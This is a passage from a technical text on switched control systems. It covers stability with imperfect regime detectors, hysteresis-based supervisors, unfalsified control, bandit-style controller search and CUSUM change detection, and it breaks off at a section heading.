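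It would be reasonable to ignore events this rare if they were the only difference between the two limits. But smaller excursions also become more common. Let *s* be the positive number for which

(1 − *p*) × 0.819^*s* + *p* × 1.492^*s* = 1.

The probability that *x* ever reaches *K* times its starting value is then at most *K*^(−*s*). At the mean-square limit, *s* = 2, so the probability of a tenfold increase is at most 1%. The bound is about 5% at a 25% error rate and about one in six million at a 5% error rate. A tenfold increase takes *x* from 0.1 to 1, where the actuator in the previous section could no longer bring it back. The bound does not account for the actuator's limit while *x* is rising to 1.

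Noise makes the mean square matter even more, because each disturbance starts a new excursion. If an independent disturbance of fixed variance enters at every step, the variance of *x* settles at about 3 times the disturbance variance with perfect recognition, 4 times with 5% errors and 54 times with 20% errors. If the error rate is above the mean-square limit, the variance of *x* grows without bound.

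An error rate also means little unless we know how long each error lasts. If the recogniser chose every 0.01 seconds, with independent errors, the mean-square limit would be 32%. If it chose every half second, the limit would be 1.6%, because one error would multiply *x* by more than 7. But faster sampling only helps if the errors are independent. A bad sensor reading that lasts half a second will cause errors for that long at either rate.

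### Errors that come in runs

If the recogniser is wrong 5% of the time and each error has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the average run of errors lasts two steps. A typical *x* still shrinks by about 16% a step, as it would with independent errors, because the share of wrong steps is the same.

The mean square, however, shrinks by 25% a step with independent errors at a rate of 5% and grows by 15% a step with clustered errors. Each further error in a run halves the run's probability but multiplies *x*² by 2.226, so the run's contribution to the mean square grows by a factor of about 1.11 with each step.

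This factor exceeds 1 whenever the chance that an error repeats is above 45%. Above that threshold, making errors rarer cannot restore mean-square stability, because even an error that occurs once in a million steps may start a run whose expected effect is infinite. At an error rate of 5%, the threshold is slightly lower, about 41%.

Stability also depends on more than the average length of the error runs. Suppose every run lasted exactly two steps, with the same 5% error rate and the same kind of random gaps between runs. The expected square would shrink, because no run could last long enough to dominate it. A designer can therefore improve stability a great deal by putting a hard limit on how long an error can last, even without reducing the number of errors.

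### Markov jump linear systems

The errors so far have been random, but the regime has not mattered because both regimes of the reversible system have the same growth and decay rates. In most systems the regimes differ, so the analysis has to track how the system switches between them. The usual model is a jump linear system. *Stochastic stability properties of jump linear systems* (Feng, Loparo and colleagues, 1992) describes this as a family of linear systems with randomly jumping parameters, used to model failures and changes in structure. In a *Markov* jump linear system, the probability of the next regime depends only on the current one.

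Do Valle Costa, Fragoso and Garcia Todorov (2015), in *A Detector-Based Approach for the H₂ Control of Markov Jump Linear Systems*, add an imperfect recogniser to this model. The controller does not see the regime but receives a signal from a detector. The same three researchers' conference paper of 2014, *A New Approach for the H2 control of Markov Jump Linear Systems*, sets out the calculation. It needs three sets of numbers:

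- *p*ᵢⱼ, the probability that regime *i* is followed by regime *j*;
- αᵢₗ, the probability that the detector reports *l* when the true regime is *i*;
- *A*ᵢₗ = *A*ᵢ + *B*ᵢ*K*ₗ, the closed loop in regime *i* under the controller for report *l*.

The *A*ᵢₗ are the entries of the table of controllers and regimes, now in discrete time. The calculation follows the matrix *Q*ᵢ(*k*), which is the expected value of *xx*ᵀ at step *k*, counting only the runs that are in regime *i* at that step. It changes according to

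*Q*ⱼ(*k* + 1) = Σᵢ Σₗ *p*ᵢⱼ αᵢₗ *A*ᵢₗ *Q*ᵢ(*k*) *A*ᵢₗᵀ.

Each pairing of regime and report transforms the second moments differently, and the formula adds the results, weighted by their probability. The formula is linear in the *Q*ᵢ, so an engineer can stack all their entries into one vector and write the formula as a single matrix. The system is mean-square stable exactly when the spectral radius of this matrix, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. With *N* regimes and *n* state variables, the matrix has *Nn*² rows, so two regimes and four state variables give a 32-by-32 matrix, which a computer can check quickly.

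The toy aircraft shows what this test adds. Its factor is 0.3 when matched, and 1.05 in slow flight or −2.7 in fast flight when mismatched. With one state variable, the matrix has a single entry for each transition from regime *i* to regime *j*. That entry is *p*ᵢⱼ times the average squared factor in regime *i*. Let each regime continue to the next step with probability 0.9, so that the aircraft spends half its time in each, and compare two detectors that are both right 70% of the time:

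| | Correct in slow flight | Correct in fast flight | Spectral radius | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 50% | 90% | 0.75 | shrinks by 25% a step |
| Second detector | 90% | 50% | 3.3 | more than triples each step |

The first detector makes most of its mistakes where they do little damage. A typical run shrinks with either detector, so neither overall accuracy nor typical behaviour distinguishes them. The engineer needs the detector's error rate in each regime and the growth that each error causes.

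### Designing the controllers for an imperfect detector

Costa and colleagues use the same model to design one controller for each *report*, taking into account every regime that might lie behind it, rather than designing one for each regime and relying on the detector to pick correctly. They write the stability requirement as a set of linear matrix inequalities, a kind of constraint that standard software can solve. If the software finds a solution, the gains *K*ₗ follow from it and the closed loop is mean-square stable. Failure to find a solution does not in general prove that no such gains exist, but it does in some special cases, including when the next regime does not depend on the current one.

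The best gain for the reversible system can be worked out by hand. Suppose the controller applies *u* = −*kx* after a report of the normal regime and *u* = +*kx* after a report of the reversed one, with independent errors every 0.1 seconds. At a 5% error rate, the best *k* is about 7.4, which reduces the mean square by 47% a step, compared with 25% for the original gain of 3. At a 20% error rate, the best *k* is only about 3.5, because a strong command does more harm when its direction is less certain. Above an error rate of about 21.3%, no gain makes the mean square shrink. The original design therefore already tolerated close to the highest error rate possible for controllers that use only the latest report. A tougher system would need a better recogniser or one that combines several reports.

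In their first numerical example, Costa and colleagues vary γ, the probability that the detector identifies the regime correctly. The system has two regimes, four state variables and randomly chosen dynamics, and γ is the same in both regimes. They measure performance by the H₂ cost, which is based on the total expected squared output after a unit impulse to each disturbance input. This cost is highest at γ = 0.5, where the reports carry almost no information. At γ = 0 the detector is always wrong, but the cost is the same as with perfect detection because the design uses the error probabilities and can reverse the reports. An ordinary supervisor, which assumes each report is correct, would choose the wrong controller at every step.

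The second example uses Samuelson's macroeconomic model, with regimes that include "normal" and "boom". The detector identifies the other regimes correctly but mistakes the normal regime for a boom with a probability of up to 60%. The method still finds stabilising gains at that error rate, which is nearly three times the limit for the reversible system. This is possible when one controller can handle both of the regimes that the detector confuses, unlike in the reversible system, where no controller can handle both.

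### Detection delays with a long tail

In these examples, the detector's errors are independent from one step to the next, but many real detectors miss a change for some time and then recognise it. Mariton studied delays and false alarms together in *Detection delays, false alarm rates and the reconfiguration of control systems* (1989), an early work on systems that change controllers after a failure. The faults and the detector's decisions can be modelled as two random processes, an approach that Tao traces to the same year in *Stochastic Fault Tolerant Control* (2007).

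In the simplest version, the delay has an exponential distribution, so the chance of detection in the next instant is the same however long the detector has already been looking. For the reversible system in continuous time, let mismatches begin at an average rate of *r* per second while the controller is matched, and let them end at an average rate of ν per second. *V* grows at rate 8 during a mismatch and decays at rate 4 otherwise, and the equations for its expected value give the condition

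ν > 8 + 2*r*.

The average mismatch must therefore last less than one eighth of a second, however rarely mismatches begin. If it lasts 0.1 seconds, then ν = 10 and mismatches must begin less than once per second of matched time. Regime changes and false alarms both count toward this limit, provided that the detector corrects a false alarm as quickly as it notices a real change.

The result depends strongly on the shape of the delay's distribution. In the following comparison, the average delay is always 0.2 seconds and the lengths of the matched stretches are exponentially distributed. The last two columns give the average length that these stretches must exceed.

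| Detection delay | For a typical run to decay | For the mean square to decay |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 1.0 s |
| Sum of two exponential delays averaging 0.1 s each | 0.4 s | 6 s |
| One exponential delay averaging 0.2 s | 0.4 s | no length is enough |

A data sheet that gives only the average delay would describe all three detectors identically. The exponential delay is the worst of the three because it produces very long delays most often. It is popular because it is also the easiest to handle mathematically. Tao points out that it fits a detector that compares only the latest measurement with a threshold. But two common methods, the cumulative sum test and the sequential probability ratio test, accumulate evidence, so detection becomes more likely over time. For these he suggests modelling the delay as a sum of several exponential delays, as in the middle row. He cites a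 fault-tolerant navigation system that used a sequential test, where a sum of two equal exponential stages approximated the delay well.

Mahmoud (2003), in *Continuously variable duration Markov models for detection delays in linear jump systems*, likewise proposes three models of the delay, including a Markov chain and a continuous random variable. In the reversible system, the choice between such models determines whether the design passes.

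### When the error probabilities are unknown

The spectral-radius test is exact for the model, but it takes the detector's error probabilities, αᵢₗ, as given. Costa and colleagues extend their design to cover uncertainty in the system's dynamics and in the probabilities of regime changes, but they still treat the αᵢₗ as fixed and known.

Estimating them well takes a lot of data, particularly when errors cluster. A log of 1,000 samples with a 5% error rate contains about 50 errors. If 40% of them are followed by another error, the standard error of that figure is about 7 percentage points, which is too large to tell whether the true figure is above or below the reversible system's mean-square limit of 41%. Reducing the standard error to one point takes about 2,400 errors, or 48,000 samples. Collecting them takes only 80 minutes at ten samples a second, but the log has to include the conditions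 in which the recogniser does badly.

Persiani, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) do not need these probabilities in *Control of Markov Jump Linear Systems with Uncertain Lumpable Cluster Observations*. Their controller observes only which group of regimes contains the true one. In an example they take from earlier work, the groups are "apparent normal", which contains both normal operation and an undetected fault, and "apparent fault", which contains a detected fault. The probability of moving from one group to the other is also uncertain, because it depends on the hidden regime. They design one controller per group to minimise the worst-case cost under their uncertainty model, and give conditions under which the closed loop is mean-square stable.

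This instead assumes that the true regime always belongs to the group the detector reports, though the detector need not identify the exact regime. In the example, a false alarm in normal operation would violate this assumption unless the designer also put normal operation in the "apparent fault" group. Overlapping groups are safer, but each controller must then handle more regimes, and no single controller can handle a pair of regimes like the reversible system's.

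### When errors depend on the past or on the state

Costa and colleagues also assume that, once the regime is known, the detector's report depends on nothing else, including its earlier reports. This rules out clustered errors. An engineer can model them by adding the detector's condition to the regime, so that "normal regime, detector working" and "normal regime, detector failing" become separate states of a larger Markov chain.

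Ogura and colleagues take a similar approach for a controller that sometimes receives no report. One of their cases is the Gilbert–Elliott channel, a communication link that switches at random between a good state, when it delivers the regime, and a bad state, when it delivers nothing. Failures therefore come in bursts. Between deliveries, the controller relies on the last regime it received, and its gains may also depend on how old that information is. Ogura and colleagues combine the regime, the channel state, the last reported regime and a counter for its age into one larger chain, then apply the standard stability test to it. With two regimes and a counter that runs to five, this chain has 22 states. The model covers missing and outdated reports but not false ones, and it requires the channel to fail independently of the regime.

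Dependence on the system's state *x* is harder to include, because *x* is continuous and the controllers influence it, but this dependence is almost unavoidable. Tao notes that the time needed to detect a fault depends on the state when the fault occurs, and the toy aircraft's recogniser could hardly tell its regimes apart when the deviation was small.

This dependence can help. Suppose the reversible system's recogniser guesses at random while |*x*| is below some level but is wrong only 1% of the time above it. Small deviations then tend to grow and large ones to shrink, so |*x*| hovers around that level. Over a long run, the logarithm of |*x*| neither rises nor falls on average, which requires one third of the choices to be wrong. A recogniser with a measured accuracy of 67% therefore keeps the system within bounds, although *x* never settles at zero.

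With the opposite dependence, the recogniser is wrong 1% of the time when *x* is near zero but guesses at random once |*x*| exceeds the level. In quiet operation *x* stays near zero, so the logged accuracy is 99%. If a gust or a sudden load then pushes *x* well past the level, *x* typically grows by about 10% a step from then on. The system would still easily pass the spectral-radius test if the test used the measured 1% error rate.

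A neural-network recogniser may well behave in this second way, because a large excursion can take it outside the conditions on which it was trained. As of October 2026, no published mean-square analysis of a control loop with such a recogniser appears to let the error probabilities vary with the state. An engineer can still look for the problem by deliberately pushing the system to large deviations and recording the error rate and the length of error runs separately for each regime and range of deviation. If the error rate rises with the deviation, the worst rate in the range where the system must recover is a safer input for the test than the overall average.

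## Selecting a controller by comparing prediction errors

If an engineer has a model of each regime, a supervisor can run all the models alongside the real system and apply the controller designed for the one that best predicts the measurements. Control engineers call this estimator-based supervision. Its stability proof does not need the recogniser's error probabilities, and it holds even if the supervisor chooses a wrong model, provided that model keeps predicting well.

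### Predictors, scores and the switching rule

The supervisor that Hespanha and Morse analyse has one predictor for each candidate model. All the predictors receive the same commands and measurements, whichever controller is acting. For the reversible system, d*x*/d*t* = *x* + *bu*, the predictor for regime *p* could compute an estimate *x̂*ₚ from

d*x̂*ₚ/d*t* = *x* + *b*ₚ*u* + 4(*x* − *x̂*ₚ),

where *b*ₚ is +1 or −1 and the last term pulls the estimate back toward the measurement. The prediction error *e*ₚ = *x̂*ₚ − *x* then follows

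d*e*ₚ/d*t* = −4*e*ₚ + (*b*ₚ − *b*)*u*.

With the right model, *b*ₚ = *b* and the error dies out. With the wrong one, every command adds to the error.

A single error may be due to noise, so the supervisor keeps a running score *J*ₚ of squared errors for each model:

d*S*ₚ/d*t* = −2λ*S*ₚ + *e*ₚ², *J*ₚ = *S*ₚ + *J*₀.

The forgetting rate λ determines how quickly old errors lose their influence. At λ = 0.1 per second, the weight of an error falls to 37% after five seconds. *J*₀ is a small positive floor that prevents negligible errors from deciding the comparison when both scores are close to zero.

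The supervisor keeps the current model until its score is at least 1 + *h* times the lowest score, then switches to the model with the lowest score. With *h* = 0.5, it switches once the current model's score is 1.5 times the lowest. This rule is called scale-independent hysteresis because it depends only on the ratio of the scores, so a disturbance that doubles every score does not change the choice.

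Hespanha et al. (2003) criticise a fixed dwell time for keeping a failing controller in place. Hysteresis instead lets the supervisor switch as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

### Why the chosen model need not be the true one

Suppose the supervisor of the reversible system has chosen model *p*. Under that model's controller, the predicted rate of change is −2*x*, so the true rate is

d*x*/d*t* = −2*x* + (*b* − *b*ₚ)*u*.

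The last term also drives the prediction error, with the opposite sign. If the term is small, *x* decays almost as it would under the matched controller. If it is large enough to make *x* grow, the prediction error also grows, and the model's score rises until the supervisor stops using that model.

Hespanha and Morse prove this for linear systems in general. The combined state of the predictors and the acting controller behaves like a stable linear system, with the chosen model's prediction error as its input. The true system affects this state only through that error, so the proof does not need the growth rates of the mismatched pairs, which were central to the mismatch budget.

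It also needs the supervisor not to switch too often between the stable systems, and the errors of the chosen models to stay limited. The hysteresis rule ensures both. For *m* candidate models, the accumulated squared error of the models the supervisor chose, calculated with the same forgetting, is at most *m*(1 + *h*) times the true model's score.

The proof does not rule out the supervisor trying a destabilising controller. Suppose the true system is d*x*/d*t* = 4*x* + 2*u* and a rival model is d*x*/d*t* = *x* + *u*. Under the control *u* = −3*x*, both give d*x*/d*t* = −2*x*, so measurements cannot distinguish them. Choosing the rival does no harm if its controller is also *u* = −3*x*.

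But suppose that the rival's controller is *u* = −1.5*x*, which would stabilise the rival model. In the true system, *x* then grows at rate 1. The rival model predicts decay at rate 0.5, so its error grows along with *x* and the supervisor eventually switches back, but only after the wrong controller has begun to destabilise the system. *Unfalsified Adaptive Control* (Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon, 2007) raises this objection to model-based switching, and adds that such a failure is more likely when the new controller differs greatly from the one it replaces.

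### The average dwell time that hysteresis guarantees

Earlier proofs for hysteresis switching relied on showing that switching eventually stops. Hespanha and Morse note that it rarely does when there is noise. The known methods that did stop switching despite noise needed a bound on the noise, given in advance or estimated during operation, and usually performed poorly at first. Hespanha and Morse's proof allows switching to continue indefinitely but limits its average rate.

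To derive this limit, we multiply every score by *e*^(2λ*t*). This leaves the ratios between the scores unchanged, so the supervisor would make the same decisions. The scaled scores *G*ₚ = *e*^(2λ*t*)*J*ₚ never decrease, because the multiplication cancels the forgetting.

The supervisor chooses the model with the lowest scaled score and drops it only when its scaled score is at least 1 + *h* times the lowest at that moment. The lowest scaled score cannot fall in the meantime, so a model's scaled score grows by a factor of at least 1 + *h* between being chosen and being dropped.

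Now let the supervisor switch *N* times between times *s* and *t*. With *m* models, at least one of them accounts for *N*/*m* or more of the stays. By the start of its last stay, its scaled score has grown by a factor of at least (1 + *h*)^(*N*/*m* − 1). But it was the lowest at that moment, so it was no higher than the true model's scaled score. The true model's prediction error is bounded, which means that its scaled score grows no faster than a constant times *e*^(2λ*t*). Therefore

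(*N*/*m* − 1) × ln(1 + *h*) ≤ 2λ(*t* − *s*) + a constant.

Solving for *N* gives the average-dwell-time condition *N* ≤ *N*₀ + (*t* − *s*)/τ, with

τ = ln(1 + *h*) / (2λ*m*).

For two models with λ = 0.1 per second and *h* = 0.5, the guaranteed average dwell time τ is 0.405/0.4, or about 1.0 second. The engineer calculates the average dwell time that the closed loops require, then chooses *h* and λ so that τ is at least that long. λ must also be smaller than the decay rate of the slowest loop.

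The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of models increases. With 20 models and the same settings, τ is about 0.1 seconds. To restore it to one second, the designer would have to make the memory of past errors ten times longer or make the supervisor wait until another model's score is almost 60 times lower. Like other worst-case limits, the formula may greatly overstate how often a real supervisor switches.

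In the derivation above, the constant *N*₀, which limits bursts of switching, contains the term *m* ln(*J*_max/*J*₀)/ln(1 + *h*), where *J*₀ is the floor and *J*_max is the highest score that noise can give the true model. For two models and *h* = 0.5, reducing the floor tenfold adds about 11 switches to the permitted burst if *J*_max stays the same. A floor far below the noise level therefore allows long bursts, even though it doesn't affect the average dwell time.

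### The cost of a larger margin

Raising *h* from 0.5 to 1.25 doubles the guaranteed average dwell time to about 2.0 seconds, because 2.25 is the square of 1.5. It also slows the correction of mistakes. Suppose the two models have had constant squared errors for a long time, and a change of regime then swaps the larger error with the smaller one. If the floor is negligible and λ is 0.1 per second, the supervisor takes this long to switch:

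| Larger squared error ÷ smaller squared error | Delay with *h* = 0.5 | Delay with *h* = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 s | 6.6 s |
| 4 | 5.5 s | 8.6 s |
| 2 | 8.0 s | never |

In the last row, the wrong model's score never reaches 2.25 times the right model's, so the supervisor with the larger margin keeps the wrong model indefinitely. The larger margin also raises the general bound on the chosen models' accumulated error from 3 to 4.5 times the true model's score.

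A delay of five seconds would be disastrous in the reversible system, where *x* grows by a factor of 55 every second under the wrong controller. However, this growth increases the prediction error, so the supervisor reacts much sooner. Suppose *x* is close to zero, both scores are at a floor of *J*₀ = 0.001, and the actuator reverses. With the predictors given earlier, the old model's score rises to about 0.001 + 0.069*x*², while the new model's score stays at the floor. The supervisor switches when *x* reaches about 0.085 with *h* = 0.5, or 0.135 with *h* = 1.25. The larger margin delays the switch by only 0.11 seconds, but *x* is 58% larger by then.

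This recogniser's detection delay therefore depends on where *x* starts. If *x* starts closer to zero, the switch comes later but at the same value of *x*. The designer can use that value to choose the floor. With *h* = 0.5, a floor of about 0.14 would let *x* reach 1 before the supervisor switched, and the actuator in the earlier example could not bring it back from there.

Old prediction errors can increase the excursion. If a sudden disturbance had pushed *x* to 0.1 two seconds before the reversal, the new model's score would still include the errors it made while the old regime was active. With *h* = 0.5, *x* would reach about 0.17 before the switch, twice as far as without the disturbance. Forgetting old errors faster would reduce the excursion, but it would shorten the guaranteed average dwell time in the same proportion.

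### When the system changes

The theorem of Hespanha and Morse assumes that the system is linear and does not change, and that one of a finite set of models matches it exactly. Under these assumptions, all signals stay bounded for any bounded noise and disturbance if λ/ln(1 + *h*) is small enough. The theorem gives no limit on how large the signals may become or how long the supervisor may take to find a suitable controller.

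The derivation assumes that one model is right throughout the period, so it fails when the regime changes. *Supervisory Control of Uncertain Linear Time-Varying Systems* (Vu and Liberzon, 2011) extends the theory to systems whose parameters change over time. It proves that the supervisor can still stabilise the system if the parameters change slowly enough, as specified by dwell-time and average-dwell-time conditions. The result also covers unmodelled dynamics (behaviour that the candidate models leave out), as long as their effect is small enough.

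This extension requires a stricter condition on noise and disturbances. Hespanha and Morse only require them to be bounded, whereas Vu and Liberzon also require their peak values to be small enough. For a system that switches between regimes, the average-dwell-time formula is therefore a limit on the supervisor's own switching. Whether the supervisor can follow the regime changes depends on how often they occur, how large the disturbances are and how quickly the scores respond.

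### Testing one controller at a time

In March 2026, Sun and Jadbabaie studied how long it takes to find the right controller. Their supervisor does not have access to the full state of the system and has *N* candidate models, one of which is exactly right. It applies one controller for an episode of fixed length, then scores that controller 1 or 0. The controller scores 1 only if it passes two tests.

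The first test checks for instability. The supervisor estimates the state at the start of the episode from the first few measurements, then uses the controller's own model to predict the final measurement. The controller fails the test if the actual measurement is too far from the prediction. Even a small disturbance early in the episode can grow into an error this large by the end if the controller is destabilising. If the episode is long enough, the test flags a destabilising controller with probability at least 2/5.

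That figure comes from the random disturbance just after the initial measurements. With a probability of more than 4/5, this disturbance is large enough for its effect to exceed the threshold by the end of the episode. But other disturbances and the error in the estimated starting state may partly cancel this effect. By symmetry, they have the opposite sign half the time, so Sun and Jadbabaie count only half of the cases as certain detections. A longer episode can raise the guaranteed probability to at most one half.

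The second test is meant to detect mismatched controllers that happen to keep the system stable. The supervisor estimates how the measurements respond to the small random signal it adds to its commands, and compares this with the response that the controller's model predicts. If the two differ by more than a set threshold, the controller fails. A stabilising but mismatched controller fails this test with a probability of at least one half.

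Sun and Jadbabaie set the thresholds so that the matched controller passes both tests with a probability of at least 14/15. A destabilising controller passes both with a probability of at most 3/5. Its probability of passing five trials in a row is therefore up to 8%, and the system's state may grow during each trial.

Since one episode can mislead, the supervisor has to decide which controllers are worth trying again. It uses a method from the multi-armed bandit problem. After trying every controller once, it chooses the one with the highest value of

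average score + √(*a*/*q*),

where *q* is the number of times it has tried that controller and *a* sets the strength of exploration. The second term favours controllers with few trials. As a bad controller accumulates trials, this bonus shrinks until it can no longer make up for the lower average score. The difference between the guaranteed pass rates is 14/15 − 3/5 = 1/3, so, unless the average scores are unusually misleading, the supervisor tries a mismatched controller no more than about 36*a* times. At the end, it commits to the controller it has chosen most often.

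Each episode starts in the state where the previous one ended, but the guarantees of both tests hold for any starting state, so Sun and Jadbabaie can still use bandit-style reasoning.

They prove that the supervisor finds the matched controller with high probability in O(*N* log² *N*) time steps, or at most a constant times *N* log² *N*. Their earlier method (2024) needed O(*N*²) steps because it tried the controllers in a fixed order and could keep an unstable one for up to O(*N*²) consecutive steps. With 100 candidates, *N*² is about five times *N* log² *N*, but the actual difference in steps also depends on the constants.

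Those constants are large. For one version of the algorithm, the proof shows that 72*N* ln(72*N*²/δ) episodes are enough, where *N* is the number of candidates and δ is the permitted probability of failure. With 21 candidates and δ = 0.05, this is about 20,000 episodes. Even if each lasted 0.2 seconds, identification could take more than an hour. Sun and Jadbabaie describe their exponential bound on the state's growth during the search as highly conservative, because it assumes that the supervisor applies all the destabilising controllers one after another. They also cite a proof by Chen and Hazan that some penalty of this kind is unavoidable when a supervisor has to test unstable controllers.

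In practice, the search can be much faster. Sun and Jadbabaie simulated a system with an unknown gain between 1 and 40, covered by 21 models whose gains increase in steps of 20%. They made the task difficult by starting the supervisor at the lowest gain when the true gain was the highest. The new algorithm produced a smaller initial excursion than a classical estimator-based supervisor with a dwell time of 0.2 seconds, but they attribute this mainly to an extra rule that ended an episode as soon as the instability threshold was crossed. The theorem assumes episodes of fixed length, so the simulation is stronger evidence for early stopping than for bandit-style selection. It covers only one scenario, for which they tuned both supervisors.

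The classical supervisor makes better use of data because it updates the scores of all the models while one controller is acting. Sun and Jadbabaie's algorithm evaluates only the active controller's model, so it has to apply a controller to learn about the corresponding model. As a next step, Sun and Jadbabaie suggest checking every model against each episode's data.

Their theorem also requires that the system stay the same, that the candidate closed loops respond differently enough to tell apart, and that every unstable loop grow by at least a known margin. It suits a system that starts in an unknown regime and then stays there. Once the supervisor commits to a controller, it stops checking for changes, so a system that switches regimes needs a separate detector to restart the search.

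### Judging controllers without a model

All of these methods need suitable models. Safonov and Tsao (1997), in *The unfalsified control concept and learning*, avoid this need by judging the controllers directly from measured data. A controller is *falsified* if the data show that it is inconsistent with the performance objective, which can happen before it has ever acted on the system. The supervisor then chooses among the remaining controllers.

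The difficulty is to evaluate a controller using data produced by another one. Suppose controller *C* computes its command *u* = *C*(*r* − *y*) from a reference *r*, which is the desired output, and the measured output *y*. For any recorded *u* and *y*, the supervisor can work backwards to the reference that would have made *C* issue the same commands:

*r̃* = *u*/*C* + *y*.

This is called the fictitious reference. If it had been the real reference and *C* had been acting, the recorded data would have been the same. The supervisor can therefore compare the recorded signals with *r̃* and estimate how well *C* would have performed. A common cost in later work is

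(‖*u*‖² + ‖*r̃* − *y*‖²) / (‖*r̃*‖² + α),

where ‖ ‖² is the total squared signal so far and α is a positive constant. The supervisor keeps the highest value that each controller's cost has ever reached and switches when another controller's value is lower by a set margin.

Stability proofs for this method show that the supervisor eventually settles on a stabilising controller if at least one candidate stabilises the system and certain technical conditions hold. But Dehghani and colleagues show that the supervisor may first replace a stabilising controller with a destabilising one. Their system is d*y*/d*t* = *y* + *u*, the same as the normal regime of the reversible system. The candidate controllers are *C*₁ = 2, which stabilises it, and *C*₂ = 0.5, which does not.

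The cost can be lower for the wrong controller. Suppose *C*₁ is acting, *y* is still near zero and α is negligible. Then *u* is about 2*r*. For *C*₁, the fictitious reference equals the real one and the cost is (4*r*² + *r*²)/*r*² = 5. For *C*₂, the fictitious reference is 4*r* and the cost is (4*r*² + 16*r*²)/16*r*² = 1.25. *C*₂ appears four times better because its cost is calculated for a much larger reference.

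In their simulations, Dehghani and colleagues start with *C*₁, use a sine wave as the reference and let the supervisor switch every 5 seconds (the dwell time). With an initial state of zero, the supervisor switches to *C*₂ for 5 seconds, then returns to *C*₁ and stays there. With an initial state of 10, it uses *C*₂ for 20 seconds and the command reaches about 7,500. With an initial state of 120, it uses *C*₂ for 35 seconds and the command exceeds 1.2 million. Shorter dwell times can increase the number of mistakes. With a dwell time of 1 second, the supervisor switches four times and uses *C*₂ for a total of 7 seconds.

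The system eventually recovers in the simulations, as the theory guarantees. But Dehghani and colleagues point out that the time spent under the destabilising controller has no fixed limit that holds for all initial states. They also prove that the cost of a bad candidate may stay bounded while a good controller keeps the signals bounded, so the data may contain no sign of the danger until the supervisor applies the bad controller. They add that other methods that assume no prior knowledge of the system may also be unable to avoid the problem, and that engineers usually know something about the system.

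Unfalsified control also has difficulty when the regime changes, because the highest past cost never falls. A controller that performed badly in one regime therefore keeps its poor record after the system enters another. *Model-Free Adaptive Switching Control of Time-Varying Plants* (Battistelli, Hespanha and colleagues, 2013) describes the original method as tailored to systems that do not change. But a supervisor that simply discards old data may keep switching and make the system unstable.

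In their solution, the supervisor estimates how strongly the real reference has been amplified in the recorded signals. It may clear the records only if this amplification is not much greater than the lowest current cost, so that it does not discard evidence of instability. They prove stability for systems that change infrequently or drift slowly, provided at least one candidate controller can stabilise the system at every moment.

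Battistelli and colleagues also warn that model-based supervision can become ineffective if the candidate models do not closely cover everything the system might do. Adding models improves coverage but reduces the average dwell time that hysteresis guarantees. In *Dealing with plant variations in multi-model unfalsified switching control*, Battistelli, Mosca and Tesi combine the two approaches by using models to decide when the supervisor can safely discard old data.

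Estimator-based supervision is the better starting point if an engineer has accurate models of a few regimes, because the engineer can also use the models to work out which wrong choices of controller would be dangerous. Unfalsified control is more attractive when good models are unavailable, but Dehghani and colleagues' example shows that it needs a separate limit on how far the state may move before the supervisor removes a controller.

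## Detecting a change of regime: delay, false alarms and hidden regimes

A supervisor that requires more evidence before it switches makes fewer needless switches but leaves the wrong controller in charge for longer after the regime changes. The theory of change detection gives the shortest possible delay for a given rate of false alarms. This delay depends on how much each measurement reveals about the regime, which may be nothing if feedback makes the measurements look the same in two regimes.

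### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

Suppose a reading *x*, such as the current model's prediction error, has a mean of 0 in the old regime and 1 in the new one, and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The evidence in each reading is its log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more likely the reading is in the new regime than in the old one. Here it equals *x* − 0.5, so readings above 0.5 count for a change and lower ones count against it.

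The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up this evidence but never lets the total *W* fall below zero:

new *W* = max(0, *W* + *x* − 0.5).

The detector raises an alarm when *W* reaches a threshold *h*. If *W* starts at 0, readings of 0.3, −0.8, 1.4 and 1.1 change it to 0, 0, 0.9 and 1.5 in turn. Without the floor at zero, *W* would fall far below zero during a long stay in the old regime, and it would have to climb back up before the detector could report a change.

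In the old regime, *W* tends to drift back to zero, and only an unlucky run of readings takes it up to *h*. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives the standard bound that the average time to a false alarm is at least *e*^*h* samples. After a real change, *W* rises by 0.5 per sample on average, so it takes about 2*h* samples to reach *h*. Raising *h* by 2.3 therefore makes the minimum average time to a false alarm ten times longer and adds about 4.6 samples of delay.

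If the readings are independent and the engineer knows their distributions before and after the change, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of all detectors with the same average time to a false alarm (*Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models*, 2023).

### How much delay a low false-alarm rate costs

If γ is the average number of samples between false alarms, the average delay in samples is roughly

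ln γ / *D*,

where *D* is the average log-likelihood ratio of a reading after the change. *D* is also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence and measures the information gained per sample. According to *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026), the ratio between the best possible delay and this formula approaches 1 as γ grows.

For a shift of one standard deviation, *D* = 0.5. With 10,000 samples between false alarms, the delay is 9.21/0.5, or about 18 samples. At 100 readings a second, this is 0.18 seconds. *D* grows with the square of the shift, so the size of the shift affects the delay much more than the false-alarm rate does:

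| Shift in the readings | One false alarm per 100 s | One per hour | One per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 0.74 s | 1.02 s | 1.28 s |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.18 s | 0.26 s | 0.32 s |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.05 s | 0.06 s | 0.08 s |

The stability budget for the reversible system assumed a delay of 0.2 seconds. A shift of one standard deviation is just large enough to be detected with that delay, but only if the engineer accepts a false alarm every 100 seconds. With one false alarm an hour, regime changes would have to be at least 0.77 seconds apart on average instead of 0.6.

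A false alarm every 100 seconds adds little mismatch time. If the supervisor needs another 0.18 seconds to correct each one, the wrong controller runs for about 0.2% of the time because of false alarms. With a regime change every 3 seconds, late detection adds another 6%. By the same formula, total mismatch time would be lowest with a false alarm about every 20 seconds, but the improvement is less than one percentage point. The engineer can therefore choose the false-alarm rate mainly for other reasons, such as wear or the jolt that each switch causes.

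The formula is only approximate at practical false-alarm rates. For the one-standard-deviation shift, the bounds in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* guarantee an average delay of at most 23 samples with a threshold of 9.21. A more accurate calculation shows that a threshold of about 7.4 is enough for 10,000 samples between false alarms, with a delay of about 15 samples.

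Correlated noise is a more serious problem, because successive readings then partly repeat the same information.

### When feedback hides the regime

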